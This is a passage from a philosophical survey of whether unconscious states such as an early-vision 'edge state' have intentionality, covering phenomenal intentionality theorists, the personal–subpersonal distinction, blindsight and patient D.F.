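The edge state plausibly meets these conditions. Later stages of visual processing use it, past responses mostly occurred when there was an edge, and this helps those stages locate the boundaries of objects. Tree rings fail the first condition, because nothing in the tree uses them. So if Millikan's account of objective representation is correct, Kriegel's tree rings are not an example of it. He could drop the example and keep the distinction. He would then be granting cognitive science more, because the distinction would separate the edge state from things that merely correlate with other things.

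### Strawson and Voltolini

Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, equates being in an intentional state with being aware of something, and uses "awareness" in a sense that requires experience. Beings without experience may "contain or constitute representations of things", but they are never in intentional states. Intentionality does not require intellectual sophistication. A baby who hears sounds in the womb has it, and so does a spider if there is something it is like to be one.

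Strawson also considers "subliminal" perception, in which someone registers a thing without experiencing it. He prefers not to call this perception, but says that it can have aboutness without intentionality. Most philosophers use the two words interchangeably, but Strawson uses "intentionality" only for awareness and "aboutness" more widely. He would presumably say the same about the edge state. If so, he allows cognitive scientists a word that Mendelovici withholds, but it is less clear that he otherwise allows them more than she does. He describes many of these choices as terminological, and thinks that most disagreement about intentionality is about how best to put things.

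Voltolini (2023), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, makes nearly the opposite concession. He thinks a state is mental if and only if it is an experience, so he denies that the edge state is mental. But he rejects the phenomenal intentionality theory and holds that unconscious states have intentionality in just the same way conscious ones do. He does not restrict intentionality to minds, and thinks that even some propositions, which are abstract objects, are about the things that make them up.

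He also argues that derived intentionality would not make an unconscious state mental. Sentences and pictures have derived intentionality, but nobody concludes that they are mental states. Anyone who counts the edge state as mental therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that its content comes from consciousness.

An obvious objection is that unfelt states help explain what people do. Voltolini cites an experiment by Marshall and Halligan on neglect, a disorder in which people fail to notice things on one side. Patients saw two pictures of the same house, one with its left side on fire. They said the pictures were the same, but when asked which house they would prefer to live in, they chose the one that was not burning. Something in them apparently registered the fire, and it is natural to call that a mental state.

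Voltolini replies that non-mental things can also help to explain behaviour. Suppose a frightening sight blocks a man's digestion, the blocked digestion makes him hallucinate, and the hallucination makes him run away. His digestion helps to explain why he runs, but it isn't a mental process. An unconscious state could likewise help to explain his behaviour without being mental.

The comparison is imperfect, because digestion does not explain anything by being about danger, whereas the patients' unconscious perception seems to matter because it represents a fire. Voltolini can accept this, since he thinks non-mental states can explain behaviour because of their intentionality. Mendelovici can't say the same about the edge state, so she has to explain its effects by what it tracks and what role it plays. In this respect Voltolini gives cognitive scientists more than she does, though he withholds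 the label "mental", which Block doubts many of them care about.

### The edge state on each view

Searle, unlike Mendelovici, thinks that eliminativism conflicts with cognitive science, because he thinks cognitive scientists posit states with genuine intentionality. He therefore regards much of their talk about unconscious representation as misguided. *Mind, Brain, and Chaos* goes further than either and does not apply even the word "representation" to unconscious states. It argues that there are no unconscious representations, although most cognitive science relies on the idea that there are.

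| View | What the edge state has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mendelovici | TR-representation | Intentionality and derived representation |
| Kriegel | Objective representation | Subjective representation |
| Graham, Horgan and Tienson | A functional role and a tracking relation to edges | Felt character (whether it has intentionality is the disputed point) |
| Strawson | Representation, and presumably aboutness | Intentionality, in the sense of awareness |
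| Voltolini | Intentionality of the same kind that conscious states have | Mentality |
| Searle | Neurophysiological properties | Intentionality, since it could never become conscious |

The entry for Kriegel covers only his two notions. His account of the ideal interpreter could also give the edge state derived intentionality.

### Does the concession grant only a word?

Cognitive scientists might find TR-representation unsatisfying, just as someone who believed in magic would be unsatisfied with the claim that there were witches in Salem in 1692 if it meant only that a court convicted people of witchcraft. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, writes that cognitive scientists often postulate entities inside a cognitive system that "stand for, or are about others". If they mean this literally, Mendelovici lets them keep the word "representation" but denies the aboutness they meant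 by it.

The natural reply is that Mendelovici denies nothing that cognitive scientists assert. People who believed in witches thought that witches could cast spells, and the courts' convictions didn't make that true. A similar extra claim is harder to find in vision science. A scientist who says that cells represent an edge will describe what makes them fire and what later processing does with the result, but is unlikely to add that their firing has the feature people notice in their own conscious thoughts, which is what Mendelovici means by "intentionality". When cognitive scientists say that a state is "about" an edge, they may only mean that it tracks edges and guides processing accordingly.

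Under this concession, scientists can also be right or wrong about what a state represents. It would be wrong to say that the edge state represents the smell of coffee, just as it would be wrong to say that the envatted brain's experience tracks S27. Scientists could discover such a mistake by checking what the cells respond to and how later stages use their response.

But the reply is less convincing when scientists make claims that facts about tracking and functional role might not settle. Two examples are the claims that the visual system assumes light comes from above, rather than merely following a rule about bumps, and that the cells make an error when a stray electrical pulse sets them off. Mendelovici can agree that the cells have failed to perform their function, if they have one, but not that their response is wrong about the table in the way a false belief would be.

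## Could unconscious processing have hidden or borrowed intentionality?

A phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept that the edge state is about an edge. The theorist could say that the state has its own felt character, which the woman looking at the cup never notices, or that it has no felt character but borrows its aboutness from states the woman does feel.

*Consciousness is underived intentionality* (Bourget 2010) considers both answers, as well as the option of denying that the processing has intentionality. Bourget holds that conscious states are identical to intentional states with original, or underived, content. The edge state looks like a counterexample, because it seems to be about an edge without being conscious or getting its content from other states. He argues that beliefs, desires and similar attitudes always have derived content, because part of believing something is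 being disposed to have other mental states. But he admits that this argument doesn't cover early vision, since the cells' response is not an attitude.

### Feelings that nobody notices

A man reading in his kitchen notices the hum of the refrigerator only when it stops. He may have heard it all along without paying attention, or his brain may have registered the sound without his experiencing it. It may be hard to tell which is right, but the possibilities are different, because having an experience is not the same as being aware of having it.

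The man could have noticed the hum if he had listened for it, whereas nobody can notice the edge state. Bourget thinks an experience could be hidden even in this stronger way. Mice probably have experiences, but it is doubtful that they can introspect them. If they can't, a state can be an experience without being open to introspection. Mendelovici and Bourget compare hidden experiences in a person's brain to her neighbour's experiences, which she isn't aware of either. They leave open whether the hidden experiences would belong to her or to another subject.

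For Bourget, there would be something it is like for the woman to have a hidden experience, even though she could not introspect it. He does not claim that such experiences exist, and recommends suspending judgment.

Pitt also allows for experiences that people are unaware of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his book *The Quality of Thought* (2024) for this. But unlike Bourget, he can't appeal to borrowed content, because he holds the strong version of the theory, which rules it out.

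Coleman distinguishes a quality from anyone's consciousness of it, and Closer to Truth's *Coleman's Panqualityism* treats this distinction as central to his view. The redness someone experiences when looking at a tomato could then also occur in a state nobody is conscious of. Such a state is not quite a hidden experience in Bourget's sense, since there would presumably be nothing it is like to be in it. If it is nevertheless about something, its aboutness comes from its quality rather than from consciousness. This allows for unconscious intentionality, but it also changes the theory. Critics may ask what makes an unfelt redness the same kind of thing as the redness people feel.

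### What would count as evidence?

The woman can't tell us whether the edge state feels like anything, because she will say that she notices nothing whether or not it involves a hidden feeling.

Bourget points out that we can observe experiences directly only through introspection, so the fact that every observed experience was open to introspection is no evidence against experiences that aren't. Similarly, an astronomer without a telescope would observe only stars visible to the naked eye, but he shouldn't conclude that there are no others.

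Eric Schwitzgebel also has more general doubts about introspection. According to a review of his *Perplexities of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a full science of the mind needs introspection but that it is unreliable, even in ordinary circumstances. If so, failing to notice an experience is weak evidence that there isn't one. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can't rely too heavily on this point, because part of their case rests on what people notice when they introspect. But they could give more weight to noticing an experience than to failing to notice one, just as someone who glances around a room can be surer that she saw a cat than that there was no mouse.

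This only removes a reason to reject hidden experiences. Bourget thinks that to find a reason to accept them, we need a well-confirmed theory of consciousness that we could apply to the states we can't introspect.

A theory that settles the matter may be difficult to confirm. Suppose researchers show the woman a very faint rim many times. Her edge cells respond the same way each time, but she reports a rim on only half of the trials, and the activity spreads to later parts of her brain only on those trials. One researcher concludes that she has no experience without the spread. Another concludes that the cells' response was an experience every time, and that the spread allowed her to notice it. Repeating the experiment will not show which of them is right. A theory supported by other cases might, but most of the evidence for it will also come from experiences that people can report.

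*An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities* (2024) claims that either the felt qualities of conscious states have no effects, or there are unconscious mental qualities too. It is hard to believe that how a pain feels has no effect on what anyone does, so the paper accepts unconscious qualities.

*Mental imagery and unconscious mental qualities* (2025) takes a similar approach to imagery. Suppose two people want to work out how many windows their house has. One pictures the front of the house and counts. The other isn't aware of picturing anything but answers just as well, and psychologists conclude that she used an unconscious image. If the visual quality of the first person's image helps him count, the second person's image may have a similar quality that helps her in the same way.

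This gives us some reason to believe in unconscious qualities, but two people can get the same answer by different methods, so we would also need evidence that their images work alike. Even then, the argument would not extend easily to the edge state. It relies on comparing an unconscious state with a conscious one that does the same job, and no conscious state seems to do the job of the edge cells.

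### How far would hidden experience spread?

Defenders of hidden experience also have to decide how much of it there is. Mendelovici and Bourget think unconscious representations come in too many kinds, with too many contents that nobody can introspect, for all of them to be felt. If they were, the woman's brain would contain hidden experiences of edges and depth, and of grammatical structure whenever somebody spoke to her.

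Someone might accept this because she thinks that any state cognitive scientists correctly describe as representing something must be felt. But engineers describe circuits in digital cameras as detecting edges, so it is not clear why she should limit feeling to brains. If she instead counts only states that closely resemble conscious ones, she can exclude the camera, but she will probably have to exclude the brain's edge-detecting state too. She might still be right about imagery and the refrigerator's hum, but she would need a different account of most of the states that are problems for her theory.

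On Coleman's view, qualities are even more widespread. According to Closer to Truth, he proposes that physics describes only the structure of the world, and that qualities of the same broad kind as felt redness or warmth underlie this structure. Tree trunks would then involve qualities too. Coleman can avoid saying that trees have thoughts by requiring more than qualities for thought. But then we need to know whether the edge state meets that further requirement, as well as whether it has a quality. He could also drop the claim about physics and still believe in unconscious mental qualities.

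Hidden experience creates a problem for vision science, too. If the edge state's content depends on how it feels, then two women could have cells that respond to exactly the same things and affect later processing in the same way, but represent different things because the women's hidden feelings differ. No vision scientist could discover this difference in content. A defender could reply that the laws of nature always match the hidden feeling to what the cells track. This may be true, but then scientists could work out the content from the tracking alone, and the feeling would add nothing to their explanations.

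### A visual system without an animal

To argue that any intentionality in early vision is borrowed, Bourget imagines that researchers remove a mouse's early visual system, including its eyes, and keep it working in isolation. He thinks we would probably not describe this system as having intentional states, and that it would seem further from having them than a digital camera does. So if early visual states are intentional at all, it must be because of their connections to the rest of the animal. He concludes that they are intentional only in virtue of their relations to other intentional states, which would make their content derived.

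We can try the same thing with the edge state by imagining the woman's edge cells alive in a laboratory dish, connected to a working retina facing a blue cup. The cells respond to the rim as they always did, and a researcher could work out where the rim was by recording their activity. But nothing uses the response to separate the cup from the table, and nobody sees the cup.

I think many people would agree that nothing in the dish is about the cup in the way a thought is. But this has several possible explanations, and only some of them support the idea of borrowed intentionality.

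The edge state might never have been about the edge. In that case, removing the cells does not take away any aboutness, and someone who denies unconscious intentionality would expect the intuition about the dish. Bourget can accept this, because he claims only that these states have derived content *if* they are intentional.

Another explanation is that a representation needs something that uses it. Later stages of processing use the cells' response in the woman, but nothing uses it in the dish. Those later stages might not be intentional states either, though. Suppose the researcher connects the dish to a robot arm, which uses the cells' response to pick up the cup by its rim. If we are now willing to say that the response represents the rim, then it seems that the response needed a user, not a conscious mind, in order to represent. Bourget could reply that the arm's controller has intentional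 states. But he finds it tempting to suppose that all derived content ultimately comes from underived content, which on his view is conscious, and the robot arm presumably has no conscious states.

Some people may not share the intuition. A heart that has stopped on an operating table still has the function of pumping blood. If what a state represents depends on the function it acquired in the past, then perhaps the cells in the dish still represent edges.

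Bourget's general argument for his thesis, which does not depend on the mouse, has as a premise that every underived intentional state is either an experience or an attitude, such as a belief or desire. If that is right, the edge state can't have underived content unless it is felt. To support the premise, he asks us to imagine Void, a being who has mental states but could not have any experiences or attitudes, and he finds that he can't. When people attribute minds to simple things, he says, they use words like "believe" and "see", as when they say that a computer believes something. But vision scientists regularly say that cells represent edges, without meaning that the cells believe or see anything. They may be wrong to think of this as a mental state, but their way of talking doesn't fit the pattern he describes.

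The thought experiment about the mouse also gives anyone who is confident that the dish contains no intentional states some reason to doubt that early vision involves hidden experiences. Bourget argues that any experience could in principle occur alone, so that a being might exist for a split second with only an experience of whiteness. If the edge state were a hidden experience that depended only on what the cells were doing, it would presumably survive in the dish. One could still reply that the experience depends on activity elsewhere in the brain.

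### Where the borrowed content would come from

Even if early visual states can have content only as parts of a larger system, we still need to know why the edge state has the particular content "edge here". Bourget describes four ways in which a mental state might get its content from other states:

- **Deference.** A child who says "the barrister wasn't nice to daddy" can believe something about a barrister, even if she hardly understands the word, because other people understand it.
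- **Composition.** The combined state of experiencing redness while believing something gets its content from the experience and the belief.
- **Dispositions.** Someone who is asleep believes that monkeys like bananas partly because she would think so if the question came up.
- **Matching.** A thought about water may be about H2O because H2O fits a description that the thinker has in mind, such as "the watery stuff around here".

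The edge cells do not defer to anybody, they have no conscious states as parts, and the woman has no description in mind for the edge to match. Dispositions look more promising because the cells' response helps to produce her experience of the rim, but the light-sensitive cells in her eye and the lamp above the table also help to produce it. Her experience is also of a whole blue cup, so it is not clear why the cells should get the content "edge here" from it rather than "cup".

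Borrowed content doesn't have to match the content of the state it comes from. Bourget thinks that people blind from birth can think about green without having experienced it, by relying on other people's words or on descriptions such as "the colour of cucumbers". But the edge cells can't use words or descriptions. Bourget allows that there may be other ways of deriving content, and the borrowing view seems to need one. Kriegel offers one in which a state's content derives from what an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it.

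### What each answer costs

The answers differ most clearly when we keep the cells' behaviour the same and change what surrounds them.

| Answer | Cells in the woman | Cells in the dish | Similar cells in an animal that is never conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Not about the edge | Not about the edge | Not about the edge |
| Hidden experience | About the edge, if their response has the right felt character | About the edge, if that felt character survives | Not about the edge, since the animal feels nothing |
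| Borrowing | About the edge | Not about the edge | Not about the edge |
| Tracking theory (outside the camp) | About the edge | Depends on whether the theory requires a present user | About the edge |

Suppose biologists find cells in an insect that respond to edges and help it land on leaves. If unconscious processing borrows its intentionality from conscious states, then whether the cells' response is about edges would, oddly, depend on whether insects are conscious. Nobody knows whether they are, and the answer doesn't seem relevant to how the insect lands. Biologists would probably use the same explanation either way.

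Denial avoids this problem because it treats the woman and the insect alike. In a 2018 paper, Mendelovici and Bourget prefer denial to borrowing and argue that it is at least as conciliatory towards cognitive science. They disagree with tracking theorists about the nature of the woman's conscious experience, not the nature of the edge state. Borrowing lets scientists keep the word "about", but it makes the edge state depend on consciousness in a way most of them never intended.

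Denying intentionality is less attractive for unconscious thinking, because thoughts are standard examples of intentional states. In *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, Lennon discusses the objection that phenomenal theories wrongly refuse to attribute thoughts to creatures that have them. One version of the objection relies on psychologists' research into unconscious thought, and Lennon argues that the phenomenal view can resist this version. But if people solve problems by thinking about them unconsciously, it would be strange to say they were not thinking about anything. Positing hidden experience looks more appealing here than in early vision, since the unconscious thought might closely resemble a conscious one.

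A phenomenal intentionality theorist can give different answers in different cases. For the edge state, denying that it has intentionality seems to me the easiest answer to defend, since there is little evidence of a hidden feeling and no good account of how the state would borrow its content. But this assumes that what the state tracks and the role it plays are enough for vision scientists' explanations. If those explanations also require the state to be right or wrong about the edge, denial will be harder to defend.

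## Is the personal–subpersonal line the same as the conscious–unconscious line?

The personal–subpersonal distinction differs from the conscious–unconscious one. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green. The belief is personal, because it is hers and not just her visual or language system's, but she feels nothing. The two distinctions are easy to confuse in examples like the edge state, which is subpersonal and unconscious, and the woman's thought that the rim is chipped, which is personal and conscious. Many philosophers write "subpersonal" when they seem to mean "unconscious". The phenomenal intentionality theory makes a claim about feeling, so its defenders need to know whether they can state it using the personal–subpersonal distinction.

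### What Dennett distinguished

In 1969 Dennett distinguished the level of "people and their sensations and activities" from the sub-personal level. If someone asks why a woman dropped a hot cup, we can answer that it hurt. If they then ask how pain makes people drop things, Dennett thought we could give no further answer of that kind. We have to talk about nerves and the brain, and then we are no longer talking about pain. According to Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), Dennett did not think the distinction was entirely new, since it was implicit in Ryle and Wittgenstein. Hornsby defends his early view that the personal level is autonomous, and complains that many philosophers have since used "sub-personal" very loosely and that Dennett himself gave up the autonomy.

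Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that the distinction is between two kinds of psychological explanation. When a stone breaks a window, we can explain why the window broke by describing the throw, or explain why glass shatters as it does by describing its molecules. Drayson calls the first explanation "horizontal" and the second "vertical". Everyday explanations of what people do are horizontal, such as saying that a woman reached for a cup because she wanted coffee and believed there was some left. A vertical explanation breaks one of her capacities, such as telling where the cup ends and the table begins, into simpler capacities of her parts.

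Some philosophers object that only a whole person can see or decide, so it is a mistake to say that part of her brain does. There is also a threat of regress, because if a little observer in her head sees the cup, we need to explain how that observer sees it. Drayson credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with the standard answer to the regress, which is that each part does something less demanding than the whole. Some cells respond to changes in brightness and others combine those responses into lines, but none of them sees a cup. Eventually the parts are so simple that biologists can explain them without psychological words.

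On this reading, "subpersonal" describes a way of explaining and does not yet divide mental states into two kinds. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, largely agrees, but he first classifies individual statements by what they are about, then classifies an explanation by the statements in it.

Personal and subpersonal explanations could mention the same states. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. If he is right, a psychologist could include the woman's belief about the coffee in a model of how her parts interact.

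Such models also include states that don't correspond to any of the person's beliefs or perceptions, which philosophers usually call "subpersonal states". Drayson thinks a better word for them is "subdoxastic", which Stephen Stich introduced in 1978. A person has no conscious access to the information in a subdoxastic state and cannot use it in reasoning or speech. The edge state is subdoxastic, and so are a speaker's stored rules of grammar. Drayson finds that philosophers quite often use "subpersonal" for Stich's distinction. Tyler Burge, for example, takes the subpersonal level to be one that introspection cannot reach. Drayson replies that a subpersonal explanation can include conscious states, and that it is a mistake to read the personal–subpersonal distinction as one between the conscious and the unconscious.

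Stich's distinction isn't quite the conscious–unconscious one either. The access he describes sounds more like Block's access consciousness than like feeling, and isolation from reasoning is different from both. A repressed Freudian wish would be unconscious, but it might combine with a man's beliefs to produce an elaborate plan. Drayson notes that psychoanalysts, like everyone else, explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, so their explanations seem to be personal-level.

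Other philosophers treat the personal level as a domain of its own. According to Drayson's later entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, members of the Pittsburgh School, including Hornsby and John McDowell, took Dennett's distinction to be a version of Sellars's distinction between reasons and causes. On their view, at the personal level we ask what a rational person ought to think or do, and at the subpersonal level we ask how the mechanisms in her brain work. These philosophers doubted that scientists could reduce the first kind of question to the second.

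### Rupert's case against a separate level

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that there is no separate personal level. He objects in particular to philosophers dismissing evidence as subpersonal, for example when they treat a finding about visual processing as irrelevant to a question about what people perceive. Rupert lists twelve supposed marks of personal-level states, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism and making an action rational. He thinks a list of differences is not enough to establish two levels, since statues and train cars also differ in many ways.

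A defender of the personal level might say that people can obviously see, remember and reason, and that cognitive scientists try to explain how. Rupert replies that they mainly try to explain data, such as reaction times and error rates. In an earlier talk, *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he says he has found no case in which scientists rejected an otherwise better model because it conflicted with what philosophers claimed to know about persons. He thinks scientists' talk of capacities like memory is mostly a convenient way of grouping results.

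He also argues that scientists' models mix states from the two supposed levels. One of his examples is a 2005 paper by Marco Perugini on explicit attitudes, which people avow, and implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from tasks such as rapid sorting. Perugini measured both kinds of attitude towards smoking and snacks, and compared several models of how they affect behaviour. In the best model for the snack study, which had 109 participants, explicit attitudes produced deliberate behaviour and implicit attitudes produced spontaneous behaviour. In the smoking study, the effect of a person's implicit attitude on whether they smoked depended on their explicit attitude.

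Rupert concedes that the snack result is compatible with two levels. A statistical model can also leave out a real distinction because the modeller didn't need it for those data. But the smoking result is a problem for anyone who wants to study explicit attitudes without implicit ones. That problem seems to count more against an autonomous personal level than against Drayson's distinction between ways of explaining, although Rupert would rather abandon both.

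He does not deny that there are beliefs or conscious states, only that they have a level to themselves. If he is right, the claim that subpersonal states are never about anything does not apply to a clear class of states, though the same claim about unfelt states still does.

### Which states belong to the person?

If Rupert is wrong, and some states belong to the person while others belong only to her parts, then comparing the two lines requires a way to tell which states are which. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses several tests. One is whether people ordinarily apply the relevant word to persons. Another is whether the person is aware of the state, but this rules out by definition any personal state she is unaware of. It also gives odd results. Most English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", and it is natural to say they know the right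 order even though they are unaware of it.

A further test is whether the state is suitably integrated into the person's behaviour. It is vague, because it is not clear how much integration is enough or whether reflexes count. But it doesn't mention consciousness, so it lets us ask whether the two lines coincide. Berger (2014), in *Mental States, Conscious and Nonconscious*, thinks that they don't and that the two distinctions are "orthogonal". If so, we might hope to find something in each part of this table:

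| | Conscious | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the person | Seeing the cup; thinking that the rim is chipped | Candidates: a sleeper's beliefs, implicit attitudes, an absent-minded driver's perceptions, blindsight |
| Belongs only to a part | No clear example | The edge state; stored rules of grammar |

The sleeper's belief is the easiest candidate to defend, although Mendelovici would say it is only a disposition, not an intentional state. The others are more interesting because they seem to affect what people do at the time.

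### Implicit attitudes and the absent-minded driver

A woman may sincerely defend anti-racist views and still sort words and pictures in line with racial stereotypes. Whether she has a racist attitude, or only some part of her does, depends on what makes an attitude personal. It is hers if a personal attitude need only guide her behaviour, but not if she must be able to introspect and endorse it. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, shows that both personal-level and subpersonal theories can accommodate such conflicts. A personal-level theorist might say that the woman holds different beliefs at different times or for different purposes, while a subpersonal theorist can ascribe the conflicting content to a subsystem.

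The sorting task does not show that the attitude is unfelt, either. She might feel slight unease and never connect it with race. So implicit attitudes belong in the top right of the table only if we assume that they count as hers and that she does not feel them.

The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. He must have perceived the road, since he stayed on it. These perceptions pass the integration test fairly easily, because they helped him to steer, brake and get where he meant to go. It would be strange to say that they belonged only to his visual system and not to him.

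It is less clear whether the perceptions were unconscious. The driver may have experienced the road and immediately forgotten it, or experienced it without paying attention. Mendelovici thinks that perceptions like his are probably felt. Stopping the truck to ask him would not help much, because the question would make him attend to the road.

Experiments on attention face a similar difficulty. Berger describes one in which people watched a basketball game and counted the passes while somebody in a gorilla suit danced across the court. Most failed to notice the gorilla. They may have had no experience of it, or experienced a dark moving shape without realising what it was.

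Unconscious thinking would be a better example if we could be sure it occurred. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues asked people to judge apartments from complicated information. Some judged immediately, some deliberated first, and others did a distracting task first. The distracted group judged best, and the researchers concluded that this group had been thinking about the apartments unconsciously. Berger notes that these results are disputed. But if they hold up, it seems natural to say that the people themselves were thinking, not merely their parts.

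### Blindsight

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and usually say they see nothing in the affected part of the visual field. Researchers ask them to guess anyway. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that a patient, D.B., could point towards lights in his blind field and distinguish an X from an O if the letters were large enough. D.B. was surprised to learn how well he had done.

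In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) had another patient, G.Y., judge whether a stimulus was present in his blind field and then bet on his answer. He was right on about 70 per cent of 200 trials, but he made the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers. They took this as evidence that he was often unaware of the information he was using.

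*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips 2021) argues that blindsight patients do have strange and very poor experiences in the blind field, but are too cautious to count them as seeing. The same caution might also lead patients to bet low when asked to wager on their answers.

Caution can greatly reduce how often a patient reports seeing a light. Suppose that an internal signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, and that a light raises its average by one unit. If the patient says "I saw something" only when the signal is at least two units above its average without a light, he will say so on only about 16 per cent of the trials with a light. But if he has to decide which of two intervals contained the light, and picks the one with the stronger signal, he will be right about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who compared the two results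 might conclude that he had unconscious vision, although he used the same signal in both tasks.

Caution can't be the whole explanation if the patient's sensitivity also differs between the tasks, since researchers can estimate the two separately. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, found that G.Y. was more sensitive when he had to choose which of two intervals contained a stimulus than when he had to say whether a stimulus was there. Sighted people looking at faint stimuli did not show this difference. Phillips suggests that patients' standards for saying "yes" are unstable as well as cautious, which would make them appear less sensitive in the yes/no task.

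In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau (2021) accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but reply that this awareness is still much poorer than the patients' ability to discriminate the stimuli would suggest. They add that a shift in someone's standard for saying "yes" may reflect a change in perception, not just in willingness to report.

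So it is uncertain whether blindsight is unconscious, and even if it is, it may not belong to the person. G.Y.'s guesses are his own voluntary acts, but it doesn't follow that the state behind them is also his. The edge state also helps the woman reach voluntarily for her cup. Berger thinks what blindsight patients see unconsciously arguably serves as a reason for their actions, since it guides their choices sensibly. But patients typically need prompting before they use the information at all, which suggests that it is poorly integrated.

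The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar dispute about people with normal vision. In one experiment, rapidly changing images shown to one eye kept people from noticing nude pictures shown to the other, but their attention still followed their sexual preferences. Phillips has suggested that such responses may be too much like reflexes to count as the person's own perception. Combined with his view of blindsight, this makes it hard to find unconscious perception that belongs to a person, because in each case he suspects either that the perception is conscious or that it isn't the person's own.

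### Patient D.F.

Carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman known as D.F. with visual form agnosia. She could see colours and textures but could hardly recognise shapes. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, showed her flat blocks of equal area, ranging from a 5-centimetre square to a 2.5-by-10-centimetre rectangle. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her estimates bore little relation to the actual width. But when she reached to pick the block up, she opened her hand by an appropriate amount before touching it.

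Milner and Goodale explained this by distinguishing two streams of processing in the brain. On their account, the ventral stream, which was badly damaged in D.F., supports conscious recognition of objects, while the dorsal stream guides the hand. Kriegel describes representations in the dorsal stream as subpersonal and those in the ventral stream as potentially personal. Drayson objects that the two-stream theory is itself a subpersonal explanation, so it treats both streams as parts of a person. She thinks Kriegel is really using Stich's distinction.

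Later experiments raised doubts about whether D.F.'s grasping was purely visual. Thomas Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF When Haptic Feedback Is Withdrawn*, used a mirror so that she saw an object in one place and reached for it in another. When there was nothing to touch at the end of the reach, her grip matched the object's size no better than her estimates did. Perhaps she had been using touch to correct her grip from one trial to the next.

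Robert Whitwell, Milner and colleagues (2014), in *DF's visual brain in action*, replied that reaching for nothing is a kind of pretending, which may depend on the damaged stream. In their version, the visible object changed in width while the object DF touched stayed the same. She could no longer learn the visible object's width by touch, but she still adjusted her grip to it. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Schenk's explanation, though it doesn't show that the two streams are always as separate as the original account suggested.

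If Milner and Goodale are broadly right, the signals that set D.F.'s grip seem to belong in the table with states that belong only to a part of a person, like the edge state. She picks up the block, so the action is hers. But by the integration test the signals do not seem to be hers, because she cannot use them to describe the block or to match its width with her fingers. Goodale and colleagues also found that her grip stopped matching the object if she had to wait two seconds after it disappeared from view. So even if we are confident that the signals are unconscious, they are not a good example of an unconscious state that belongs to a person. The absent-minded driver is not a good example either, since his perceptions do seem to be his but may well be conscious.

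### Could a conscious state belong only to a part?

Drayson claims that subpersonal explanations can include conscious states, which might suggest that the bottom left of the table is occupied. Rupert's example is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a kind of central exchange makes it available to many other systems in the brain. Scientists who use this theory put conscious states in the same model as the unconscious processing of sensory input.

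But this shows only that a model of someone's parts can include her conscious states. When the sight of the cup enters the workspace, she sees the cup, so the experience is hers and belongs in the top left. To fill the bottom left, we would need an experience that one of her parts had and she did not.

Elton (2000), in *Consciouness*, argues that consciousness, like thought and action, is found only at the personal level of explanation. This would leave the bottom left empty. Hidden experiences, if there are any, need not be counterexamples. Suppose that the edge state feels like something, although the woman can never notice it. If the feeling is hers, the state is personal, at least if having an experience is enough to make it so. If the feeling belongs to some other subject inside her head, then the state is a state of that subject as a whole. We could still call it subpersonal because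 that subject is part of her, but the same would be true of any mind inside a larger one.

Perhaps, then, every conscious state belongs to a whole subject, although not every state of a whole subject is conscious.

### Why "subpersonal" cannot stand in for "unconscious"

Suppose a phenomenal intentionality theorist argues that the edge state is not about the edge because it is subpersonal. What she has shown depends on what she means:

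- If "subpersonal" means "unfelt", she has only restated her theory.
- If it means "isolated from the rest of what the person thinks and does", she needs to explain why isolated states can't be about anything. A functional role theorist could give the same explanation without mentioning consciousness.
- If it means "mentioned in an explanation of how the parts work", her argument proves too much, because such an explanation can also mention conscious thoughts.

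Her answer would cover only subpersonal states, so it would also leave out unconscious states that belong to the person, including some of the hardest cases. If Dijksterhuis's participants really were thinking about apartments, their thoughts were unconscious but not subpersonal, and the theory has to settle whether those thoughts were about apartments.

Kriegel's *Personal Level Representation* (2012) uses the personal–subpersonal line, though he doesn't define subjective and objective representation by their levels. The paper describes an orthodox view that representation is a relation between a state and a thing, probably based on information, and that we posit representations only to explain what we observe from outside. Kriegel accepts this view of subpersonal representation but not of personal representation.

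The driver example shows why it matters which line we choose. Suppose his perceptions of the road are his own, and therefore personal, but entirely unfelt. By Kriegel's 2012 line, the orthodox view does not adequately explain how they represent the road. But they present nothing to him in experience, so it is not obvious what the orthodox view leaves out. An observer could learn a good deal about them by watching when he steers and brakes, just as a vision scientist learns about the edge state by recording when the cells fire.

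## What must an internal state do to count as a representation at all?

Phenomenal intentionality theorists who deny that the edge state is about the edge usually still let vision scientists call it a representation, because it tracks edges and guides later processing. In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) uses the term more strictly. He accepts that some unconscious states are representations, but he thinks that many of the states neuroscientists call representations merely respond to one thing and set off another, as a doorbell does.

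### The job description challenge

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Her detailed description of the hormones and filtering units may help us understand well how kidneys work, but we would still want to know what any of this has to do with representing.

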